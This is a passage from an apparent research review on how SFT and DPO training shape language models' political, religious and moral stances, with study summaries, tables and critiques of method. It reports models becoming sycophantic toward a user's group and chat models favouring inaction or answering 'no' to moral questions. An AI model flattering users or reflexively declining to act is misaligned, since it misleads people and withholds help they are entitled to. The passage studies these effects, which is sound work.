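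When the researchers put the model through SFT before DPO, that average fall in open bias scores shrank to 0.032, or about 3%. They conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. Another explanation is that a base model has to learn to behave as an assistant during DPO, which could change many of its associations at once, whereas a model that has been through SFT has already learned this. In either case, an experiment that applies DPO directly to a base model may overestimate DPO's effect when it follows SFT, as it usually does.

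Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and HH-RLHF contains little about dialect, so DPO was unlikely to change hidden bias much in their experiment. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained much more extensively, showed a different pattern. Its scores varied less between traits, but it linked nearly all of them more closely with Standard American English.

The evidence closest to a leading commercial model also favours SFT. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models behaved much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on coding tasks, and in responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

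The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests also did not cover political or religious stances. The comparison groups all the stages after SFT together, so it would miss two later stages that had opposite effects. It also can't show where the leanings in the SFT examples came from. If earlier chat models wrote some of those examples, preference training could have shaped Gemini's behaviour indirectly, as it may have for models trained on WildChat.

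### Why the results differ

The content of the preference pairs explains much of the disagreement. DPO shifted stances most when the pairs consistently contrasted two positions on the tested topics. It had small or mixed effects with general pairs, and almost no effect on hidden associations, which preference data seldom address. Bhatia and colleagues' results for ordinary and synthetic pairs are therefore compatible, and a claim such as "DPO does not change values" applies only to particular datasets.

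The choice of measure explains more of the differences in results. Sentence probabilities mostly reflect what a model learned in pretraining, and they can stay the same while its answers change. Value rankings shift strongly when a model refuses more or less often. Stance shares shift both when refusals change and when the model changes sides. A model that refuses less after DPO could therefore show no change in sentence probabilities, a large change in value rankings and a moderate change in stance shares.

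*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that the effect of a user's stated stance on Olmo 3.1 32B's agreement rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage, the sharpest rise in any of the training pipelines tested. In Yang and colleagues' tests of sycophancy, the smaller Olmo 3 7B gained only 2 to 4 points at that stage. Although the tests were different, the contrast is a reason not to assume that results from small models will hold for larger ones. Most of the stance experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

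Results also depend on how researchers divide a change between stages. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured a different trait, a model's tendency to depart silently from the task it was given. In a controlled run, SFT opened a gap of 8.7 percentage points and DPO added another 11.5, or 1.3 times SFT's contribution. The total gap after DPO was 2.3 times the gap after SFT, but this ratio makes DPO look more dominant because the total includes SFT's effect.

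Each stage also inherits the leanings of the one before. The political audit of Olmo 3, for example, found that the base model already leaned the same way as later checkpoints. To separate the stages' effects, Liu and colleagues compared five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They normally used balanced data for every stage before the last, so a strong tilt in the final model would most likely come from the last stage.

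*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) instead removes values from the SFT data. A judge model checked 50,000 of Tülu 3's SFT examples against a list of 66 values, and the researchers trained on 19,748 of those it considered unrelated to any of these values. This should reduce the influence of SFT, but it can't remove what the base model learned in pretraining. Filtering may also be less effective than it appears, since Google DeepMind's team reports that removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. Researchers who use a supposedly neutral SFT model therefore still need to measure its stances before DPO.

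## Political questions

Early studies of chat models' politics either compared base models with finished chat models or tested chat models alone, so they had no measurement from just before preference training.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to opinion polls. Four were base models, and five had further training on human feedback. According to the summary in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, the models leaned left, and more strongly after further training. The researchers suspected this was because the crowdworkers who produced the training data tended to be young, well educated and liberal. David Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave models tests designed for people and also found left-leaning answers.

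Later studies have mostly confirmed that chat models lean left. The comparison with base models now looks weaker, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' survey answers are close to an even split. The 2023 study also predates DPO.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* presents a more stable way to question a base model. The researchers showed each model a Swiss member of parliament's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions and had it predict that politician's answer to one more, repeating this for 192 members. They measured bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. In Llama 3.1 70B, instruction tuning barely changed the average size of the bias, from 9.2 to 9.4 percentage points. But on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home full-time, the bias went from +21.0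 to −26.5 points.

About 30% of the politicians agreed with that statement, so the base model's average probability of "yes" was about 51% and the tuned model's was about 3%. The base model was close to guessing, while the tuned model was almost certain that each politician would give the majority's answer. The apparent reversal may therefore be mostly a gain in confidence.

### Political content in the training data

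Ceron and colleagues looked in the training data for the source of models' political stances. They sampled documents from four pretraining collections and from Olmo 3's SFT data, and took all the English text in its DPO data. Two AI classifiers then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
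|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later phase of Olmo 3's base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The SFT and DPO data contain less political content than the pretraining collections, but that content is more one-sided. The true left-to-right ratios could be even higher, because when tested on human-labelled news articles, the classifiers recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

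Texts labelled left-leaning can differ widely. Stereotypes, inclusion and respect were among the common topics of the political documents in the SFT data. Some of these documents may be answers in which an assistant declines to generalise about a group, and a model would learn little about taxes or border control from such answers.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance without a classifier, by counting documents from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three pretraining collections that record web addresses. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning, so the result is only modest evidence of an imbalance.

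### The 239 policy statements

The researchers measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications help voters compare their views with those of political parties. For example, agreeing that all parents should get free childcare for at least three days a week counts as support for an expanded welfare state. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* uses the same collection and counts the statements in each of eight policy areas. A statement can belong to more than one area.

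| Policy area | Statements | Political side that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 32 | Left |
| Expanded social welfare state | 38 | Left |
| Liberal society | 44 | Left |
| Open foreign policy | 25 | Left |
| Law and order | 19 | Right |
| Liberal economic policy | 55 | Right |
| Restrictive financial policy | 29 | Right |
| Restrictive migration policy | 16 | Right |

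Each statement appeared in six wordings, including a negation and an opposite, and in 12 prompt formats. With 30 answers to each combination, this gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score in each area runs from −1, for constant opposition, to +1, for constant support. For the training data, the equivalent score is

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it.

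Every Olmo 3 checkpoint tended to support the four left-wing policy areas and to oppose liberal economic policy, restrictive financial policy and restrictive migration policy. The models had little consistent stance on law and order. The base model's scores were weaker, and in two of the eight areas they did not differ reliably from zero.

Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

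| Checkpoint | Compared with | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, final | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
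| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

They conclude that the match between the training data and the models' stances already exists after pretraining and grows only modestly afterwards, but they caution that the correlations are "associative rather than causal".

### Why the correlations say little about DPO

Each of these correlations rests on only eight points, four for left-wing policies and four for right-wing ones. If a model and a dataset both lean left, their scores will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. We can check this with the paper's appendix, which lists the supporting and opposing documents in the preference data for OLMo 2, the previous generation. A hypothetical model that scores exactly +0.5 in every left-wing area and −0.5 in every right-wing one has no distinctive view on any topic, yet its correlation with OLMo 2's preference data is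 0.97.

The datasets also resemble one another. The four pretraining collections correlate at 0.96 on average. By the counts in the appendix, the Pile and OLMo 2's preference data correlate at 0.97, although OLMo 2's developers did not train on the Pile. A high correlation between a model and its own data therefore can't show which dataset the model's stances came from.

The overall content of a DPO dataset also does not show how its chosen answers differ from its rejected ones. Suppose a dataset has 446 left-leaning answers and 100 right-leaning ones, roughly the ratio in Olmo 3's DPO data, and labellers chose 214 (48%) of the left-leaning answers and 60 (60%) of the right-leaning ones. DPO on these pairs would tend to move the model to the right, even though left-leaning answers are far more common in the dataset.

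Ceron and colleagues do not say whether they classified chosen and rejected answers separately. They describe the DPO data as about 255,000 documents, which is close to the number of preference pairs. Each document was therefore probably either a whole pair or just one of its two answers, and neither would allow a comparison between chosen and rejected answers. The ratio of 4.46 shows that political text in the DPO data leans left, but not whether the chosen answers lean further left or right than the rejected ones.

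On law and order, the stance in the DPO data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining collections, but the model's stance stayed weak. This suggests that a stance in the DPO data can fail to carry over to the model. A better test would score the chosen and rejected answers separately in each policy area, then compare the gap between them with the change in the model's stance from SFT to DPO. Outside researchers could run this test because Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are public.

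### Training on partisan pairs

Researchers can show cause and effect by choosing the preference pairs themselves, as Bhatia and colleagues did for immigration and abortion by swapping labels. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, tried to give models a complete ideology. They took posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts, write an instruction to match each one, and write one answer that fitted the target ideology and one that contradicted it. In a pair on President Biden's policies, the chosen answer described "devastating consequences" and the rejected answer described positive ones.

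The right-leaning dataset had 2,800 pairs and the left-leaning one had 2,300. The researchers trained small added sets of parameters in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these datasets, with β set to 0.1. During training, they asked the models for their ideology and for their opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (strongly left-leaning) to 20 (strongly right-leaning). The models also took the political compass test, which places them on an economic and a social scale.

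The scores moved in the intended direction for both ideologies, but PoliTune shows them only in charts and gives no average shift. The tests were also narrow, since two of the five prompts were identical and all five were directly about politics. The paper shows that a few thousand strongly partisan pairs are enough to change how a model describes its politics, but not what ordinary preference data would do.

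Partisan answers can differ in tone and quality as well as in stance. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* largely removes the differences in tone and quality. Each prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement from an English-language party manifesto, and the two answers in the preference pair simply agree or disagree. Each dataset has 20,000 examples, built from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements with the answer options in both orders. Agreement is the chosen answer in half of the examples, so a model can't succeed by always agreeing.

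After DPO on these pairs, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B moved in the intended direction in most of the eight policy areas. They shifted much further when trained to lean right, probably because both started on the left. The shifts were similar in German, French, Spanish and Italian, although all the training was in English. When the researchers asked for short opinion pieces instead, almost all the models still leaned left, including those trained to lean right, though these leaned left the least. Tests that force a model to agree or disagree may therefore overstate how far DPO shifts the political leaning of its ordinary writing.

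### DPO and SFT on the same political data

Neither experiment compares DPO fairly with SFT. PoliTune also used SFT, but mostly on different data. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used both methods on the same pairs. They took American opinion-poll questions and found the most common answer among Democrats, among Republicans and among groups defined by gender, education, income and marital status. An AI model rewrote each question as a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each poll answer. In each group's pairs, the chosen reply argued for that group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. The Democratic and Republican datasets each had 28,170 pairs.

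Zhao and colleagues trained four chat models, including Olmo 3 7B, separately for each group. They also tried naming the user's group in the prompt instead of training the model. The table covers new questions on which groups' most common answers differed. It shows how often a model favoured its own group's answer or another group's, averaged over all the kinds of group.

| Method | Favoured own group's answer | Favoured another group's answer |
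|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group named in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The gap between how often a model favoured its own group's answers and the other group's was 12.7 points after DPO and 7.4 after SFT, and it was widest for politics. SFT made a model more likely to favour either group's answer, whereas DPO made it slightly less likely to favour the other group's, as one would expect from a method that also learns from rejected answers.

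The scoring may favour DPO, however. Zhao and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to prepared replies, which is close to what DPO trains directly. They did not ask the models to write answers, and Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes showed that a model can rank answers correctly and still not produce them. Zhao and colleagues also used different learning rates for the two methods and trained each model only once.

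Models trained on Democrats' answers improved by 6.1 points more than those trained on Republicans' answers (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11.4). Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already moved the models to the left, which makes it harder to train them in the other direction. This result is compatible with the larger rightward shifts in the manifesto experiment because the two experiments use different measures. A model that starts on the left can move a long way to the right and still not reach the answer most Republicans give.

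Political training also affected answers about private life. The models responded to 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On a five-point scale of how strongly an answer affirmed the writer, Democrat-trained models scored 0.26 to 0.34 points higher than Republican-trained ones. The posts gave almost no clue to the writer's politics, and no prompt mentioned a political group. A developer who tests only political questions could miss this kind of change.

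### Training a model to resist slanted requests

DPO can also train a model to be less partisan. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) had five small models summarise 100 speeches and debates from the US Congress in about 100 words each. Some prompts were neutral, while others pushed for a liberal or a conservative summary with phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values". A larger Qwen model rated each summary's political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). The researchers then applied DPO (β = 0.1) and tried the slanted prompts again.

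| Model | Neutral prompt | Slanted prompt | Slanted prompt after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 4.29 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 3.98 |

(The paper's text gives the average for slanted prompts as 2.14, which does not match its own table.)

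DPO recovered about 90% of the neutrality that the slanted prompts had removed. Qwen recovered only half, while Phi and Ministral became more neutral under slanted prompts than they had been under neutral ones. Detailed instructions to set out both sides, without any training, did slightly better than DPO on average, scoring 4.16.

These effects are large, but they reflect a change in how the models follow instructions more than a change in their opinions. Before DPO, the models wrote slanted summaries because the prompt asked for them, and DPO trained them to ignore that part of the request. The experiment did not test whether DPO changed the models' answers to neutral questions. The paper also does not describe the preference pairs or report whether the test transcripts were excluded from training, so the models may have been trained on some of the debates used in the test.

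To train for neutrality on a larger scale, a developer would need people or an AI judge to choose the neutral answers. An AI judge might not be neutral itself, as Fulay and colleagues' left-leaning reward models show.

### Tests of finished chat models

Companies mostly publish results for the models they release. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts, which covered 100 topics from five political angles each. The neutral prompt on immigration, for example, is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the strongly liberal version, the user condemns "racist border militarization", and in the strongly conservative one, the user describes an invasion.

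GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All of them did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Their answers to strongly liberal prompts were more biased than their answers to strongly conservative ones.

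This test resembles ordinary use more than a political quiz does, and it can detect bias in an answer that takes no explicit side. But an answer stating a left-wing opinion can score the same as one stating a right-wing opinion, so the overall score measures the amount of bias, not its direction. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, so if it is politically biased, it might give one-sided answers and then miss the bias when grading them.

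The test also cannot show which training stage produced the 30% improvement, because it covers only finished models. OpenAI could find out by running the same prompts on checkpoints from each stage, but it has not released those checkpoints for others to test.

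## Religious questions

Like most tests of political judgements, tests of religious ones usually cover only finished chat models. An early exception is from 2022, before DPO existed, when Anthropic compared plain language models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The models completed sentences such as "The Atheist man was very", and a classifier scored how favourable each completion was. Preference training made the models more positive about every racial and religious group, but Anthropic found it hard to say whether the differences between groups had changed. Part of the difficulty was the classifier, which gave a score near zero to a description of an atheist who questions religious dogma and bases his ethics on reason and observation.

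A model can become warmer towards all religions without changing how it ranks them, so a test of religious bias needs to measure both.

### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested the advice models give about religious conversion. Their simulated user has belonged to one religion for life, now feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. They used 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 ordered pairs. Twenty models each answered for every pair, giving 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

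Let J_r be a model's average score when the user wants to join religion r, and L_r its average score when the user wants to leave it. The researchers define

Supportiveness = (1/R) Σ_r ( J_r + L_r − 2m )

Asymmetry = (1/R) Σ_r | J_r − L_r |

where R is the number of religions (14) and m is the midpoint of the scale (4). Supportiveness is positive if the model tends to encourage conversions and negative if it tends to discourage them. Asymmetry is zero only if the model is as encouraging about joining each religion as about leaving it. A model that urged every user to wait would have negative supportiveness but no asymmetry.

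Every conversion means joining one religion and leaving another, so the differences J_r − L_r add up to zero across the 14 religions. Suppose a model's answers score 4 for every conversion except those involving Jehovah's Witnesses, where they score 2 for joining and 6 for leaving. The difference is then −4 for Jehovah's Witnesses and +0.31 for each of the other 13 religions, even though the model treats those 13 identically. A slight apparent preference for one religion can therefore be a side effect of a strong aversion to another.

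Random variation also raises asymmetry, because absolute values can't cancel out. If an even-handed model's scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, its asymmetry would average about 0.3. The finding that all 20 models were asymmetric is therefore less informative than the finding that their patterns persisted when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions. However, the researchers tested rewording on only three models and four religions.

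Six people checked GPT 5.4's scoring on 28 answers, four from each point on the scale. Agreement between GPT 5.4 and the human consensus was 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 88% of the paired ratings were within one point. GPT 5.4 scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers 0.8 points higher than the human raters did, although the paper's explanation is for a difference in the opposite direction. The check shows that GPT 5.4 rates encouragement much as people do, but 28 answers across 14 religions are too few to show whether it scores the same tone differently for different religions.

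### Favoured and disfavoured religions

On average, the models most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model encouraged joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses and 17% lower for atheism, while the odds that it encouraged leaving were 58% and 103% higher. Models were therefore fairly willing to support joining atheism, but even more willing to support leaving it.

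The models agreed much less about most other religions. For nine of the 14, no supermajority of models favoured either joining or leaving (the paper is inconsistent about the threshold, giving both two thirds and 75%). On average, the models were about neutral on Buddhism, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT 5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20 was the most asymmetric model and, unlike most, favoured atheism and agnosticism. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions of any kind, while the others tended to encourage them.

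A user talks to one model at a time, so the averages are a poor guide to the advice any particular person would receive. No model campaigned for a religion, but some answers were strongly worded. Gemini told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith that the change would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses often report serious psychological harm from leaving.

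### Why an asymmetry may be justified

Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias, because religions differ in ways that matter to someone thinking of converting. Some do not accept new members, and some demand much more commitment or put more strain on family relationships. A model that mentions these difficulties may be giving good advice. They also take no position on whether models should encourage or question conversions in general, since either policy could be applied consistently.

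If the standard is equal treatment, every asymmetry is an evaluative bias, whether or not it is justified. Real differences between religions could explain the models' shared caution about Jehovah's Witnesses, but they can't fully explain why the models differ on Buddhism. Buddhism's demands on a convert are the same whichever model the user asks, so at least some of the models must weigh them differently.

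### When answers leave religion out

A model can also favour one outlook by never mentioning another. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about subjects such as forgiveness, grief and marriage. None of the questions mentioned religion. Most came from WildChat, and contributors from faith communities supplied the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each answer for any reference, even in passing, to a religious idea, practice or leader, and found one in only about 8% of answers.

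The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans how much they would expect religion to come up in answers to a larger set of 343 questions. The average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, or "maybe". The correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26.

The 8% figure probably exaggerates how often models leave religion out in general, because Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions, out of 343, with the largest gaps between expectations and answers. The scoring may also have missed some mentions of religion, since one answer that the paper presents as containing none suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper is also inconsistent about whether models mention religion more often in answers about grief or about abstract questions such as the nature of truth, so it doesn't show which topics are most affected.

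The argument that omitting religion is a bias rests on what the models suggest instead. Wingate and colleagues noticed in early trials that models often recommended a friend, teacher or coach but rarely a priest or imam, and meditation but not prayer. Each suggestion may be sensible, but together they make secular help seem the norm, although at least three quarters of people worldwide identify with a religion. A stance classifier would not detect this, because an answer that never mentions religion takes no position on it.

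There is also a good case for a secular default when the user hasn't raised religion, because the model usually doesn't know what the user believes. A suggestion to pray could feel like pressure to an atheist, and advice from one tradition could be wrong for a member of another. Secular advice, such as how to apologise to a spouse, can help people of any faith, and a religious user can easily ask for religious advice as well. Wingate and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise, and suggest that a model could mention religious support as one option or ask whether the user would like that perspective.

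The survey does not show which of these positions is right, because participants said what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they would want from an AI. The case for a secular default is strongest for "How old is the universe?", where the paper criticises a correct scientific answer for leaving out creation narratives. It is weaker for bereavement, where including clergy in a list of people to talk to adds only a few words.

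DPO could produce this kind of omission from a slight preference. Suppose, in an invented example, that a reference model mentions religion in 20% of its answers about grief, and labellers choose the answer that mentions it in 45% of the pairs where only one does. At β = 0.1, the ideal model's odds of mentioning religion are

0.25 × (0.45/0.55)^10 = 0.034,

so religion would appear in about 3% of its answers. The labellers needn't be hostile to religion, since they might just find unrequested religious advice a little presumptuous. AI judges could have a similar effect. In the EVALUESTEER test, for example, they preferred answers that treated God as unimportant.

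### What is known about the training stages

Neither study shows that this happened, because both tested only finished chat models. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that later training plays a crucial role, since differences between models, including how each treated particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. They think pretraining data alone is unlikely to produce this. But developers also use different pretraining data, so the variation can't be traced to one stage of training. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models. This suggests that the omission is unplanned, but it doesn't show where the omission comes from.

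No published study appears to follow religious judgements from a base model through SFT and DPO. The closest is the controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which models trained on a mixture of two groups' opinions exaggerated the majority's opinions. The experiment included 104 opinion-poll questions on which two religious groups gave different majority answers. On questions whose paraphrases had been in the training data, the models exaggerated more when training ended with SFT or DPO than when it ended with reinforcement learning.

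This is good evidence that DPO can give a model one religious group's opinions, but SFT can do the same. The experiment doesn't show what ordinary preference data would do, and a question that divides religious groups need not be about religion. In a related test on political parties that used balanced data, DPO left most of a model's existing leaning in place, whereas a second round of SFT removed it. If religion works the same way, a religious leaning from SFT could remain even after DPO on perfectly balanced preference pairs.

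Other studies compare models before and after several training stages at once. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports results from a psychological questionnaire given to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The chat version rated the world as less good, less safe and less "alive" (animate and intentional). The base model's scores were mostly within the human range, although answers spread evenly across the scale could also produce such scores. Meta trained the chat version with both SFT and DPO, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

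Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, report that safety training lowers stated belief in God and the supernatural in three small chat models, but they do not isolate the effect of DPO. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found that chat models give very low credence to religious beliefs when asked directly, and it calls for comparisons with base models to show how much of their treatment of religion comes from later training. Yahia and colleagues report that OLMo 2 1B's stereotype score for religion rose from 41.4% after SFT to 43.2% after DPO, a difference of only two sentence pairs.

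### Running the conversion test on Olmo 3

Researchers could fill this gap by giving the conversion test to the public base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3. They would first need to confirm that the final model shows an asymmetry, because Olmo was not among the 20 models tested. Each checkpoint would then get the same 182 prompts, and one judge would score all the answers with the checkpoint names hidden. The judge would need a separate label for answers that give no advice, which it could otherwise score as a neutral 4. The base model may give many such answers, but the most important comparison for DPO is between the SFT and DPO checkpoints.

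For each religion, the change during DPO is

C_r = ( J_r − L_r ) after DPO − ( J_r − L_r ) after SFT.

One answer per prompt would be too few. If answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error on C_r would be about 1.1 points with one answer per prompt and about 0.34 points with ten.

The table gives invented values of J_r − L_r for two religions and the most natural reading of each result.

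| Catholicism, after SFT → after DPO | Jehovah's Witnesses, after SFT → after DPO | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 → +0.8 | −0.1 → −1.5 | DPO added the asymmetry |
| +0.4 → +0.8 | −0.8 → −1.5 | DPO strengthened an existing asymmetry |
| +0.8 → +0.8 | −1.5 → −1.5 | The asymmetry came from SFT or pretraining |
| +0.8 → +0.3 | −1.5 → −0.5 | DPO reduced the asymmetry |

Supportiveness could rise in any of these cases. If DPO raised every score by half a point, the model would encourage conversions more, but the differences between religions would stay the same. That would be evidence against DPO as the source of the asymmetry. A large rise could even hide an asymmetry, because scores are capped at 7.

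If the asymmetry appeared during DPO, the next step would be to test whether the preference labels caused it. Olmo 3's reasoning model is a partial control, as it was for Nguyen, because its preference pairs don't rank ordinary chat answers. If the asymmetry appeared during DPO in the chat model but not in the reasoning model, the chat pairs would be the likely source. Training with swapped labels would be a stronger test, since C_r should change sign for most religions if the labels caused the asymmetry.

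Researchers could put the 150 everyday questions to the same checkpoints to see when mentions of religion become rarer. They would need to compare answers of similar length, because DPO often makes answers longer, and a longer list of suggestions is more likely to mention a priest.

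## Moral questions

Researchers have studied moral dilemmas more than religious questions, and a few of their tests isolate the effect of DPO, though the best-known study does not. That study, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), examined omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action. Many people feel, for example, that poisoning someone is worse than withholding the antidote, even if the person dies either way.

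Researchers gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, that found the same bias in reworded dilemmas and in everyday conflicts from Reddit.

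Some questions asked whether to make an altruistic choice, such as staying in a job you hate to help others. People made that choice about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also made it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model with this bias might say "no" both when a user asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when the user asks whether to stay. On the Reddit conflicts, the difference between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

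### Llama 3.1 before and after chat training

To find the source of these biases, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

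The comparison supports only the conclusion that something in Meta's chat training produced or strengthened the biases. It can't separate the effects of SFT and DPO, because Meta used both and the study did not test a checkpoint between them.

The base model's result is also hard to interpret, because base models often spread their answers evenly whatever the question. Centaur is a better control, since it had learned to answer this kind of question. Its lack of strong bias suggests that fine-tuning alone does not cause the problem and that the content of the training data matters.

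### A test that allows for moral disagreement

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

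Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who opposes killing it should answer "no" and then "yes". OMIT counts both patterns as consistent, so it doesn't require a model to hold any particular moral view. Answering "no" to both questions counts as omission bias, and answering "yes" to both counts as action bias.

The researchers started with 680 ambiguous scenarios and wrote two versions of each. A language model then answered them from five philosophical perspectives: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

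| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

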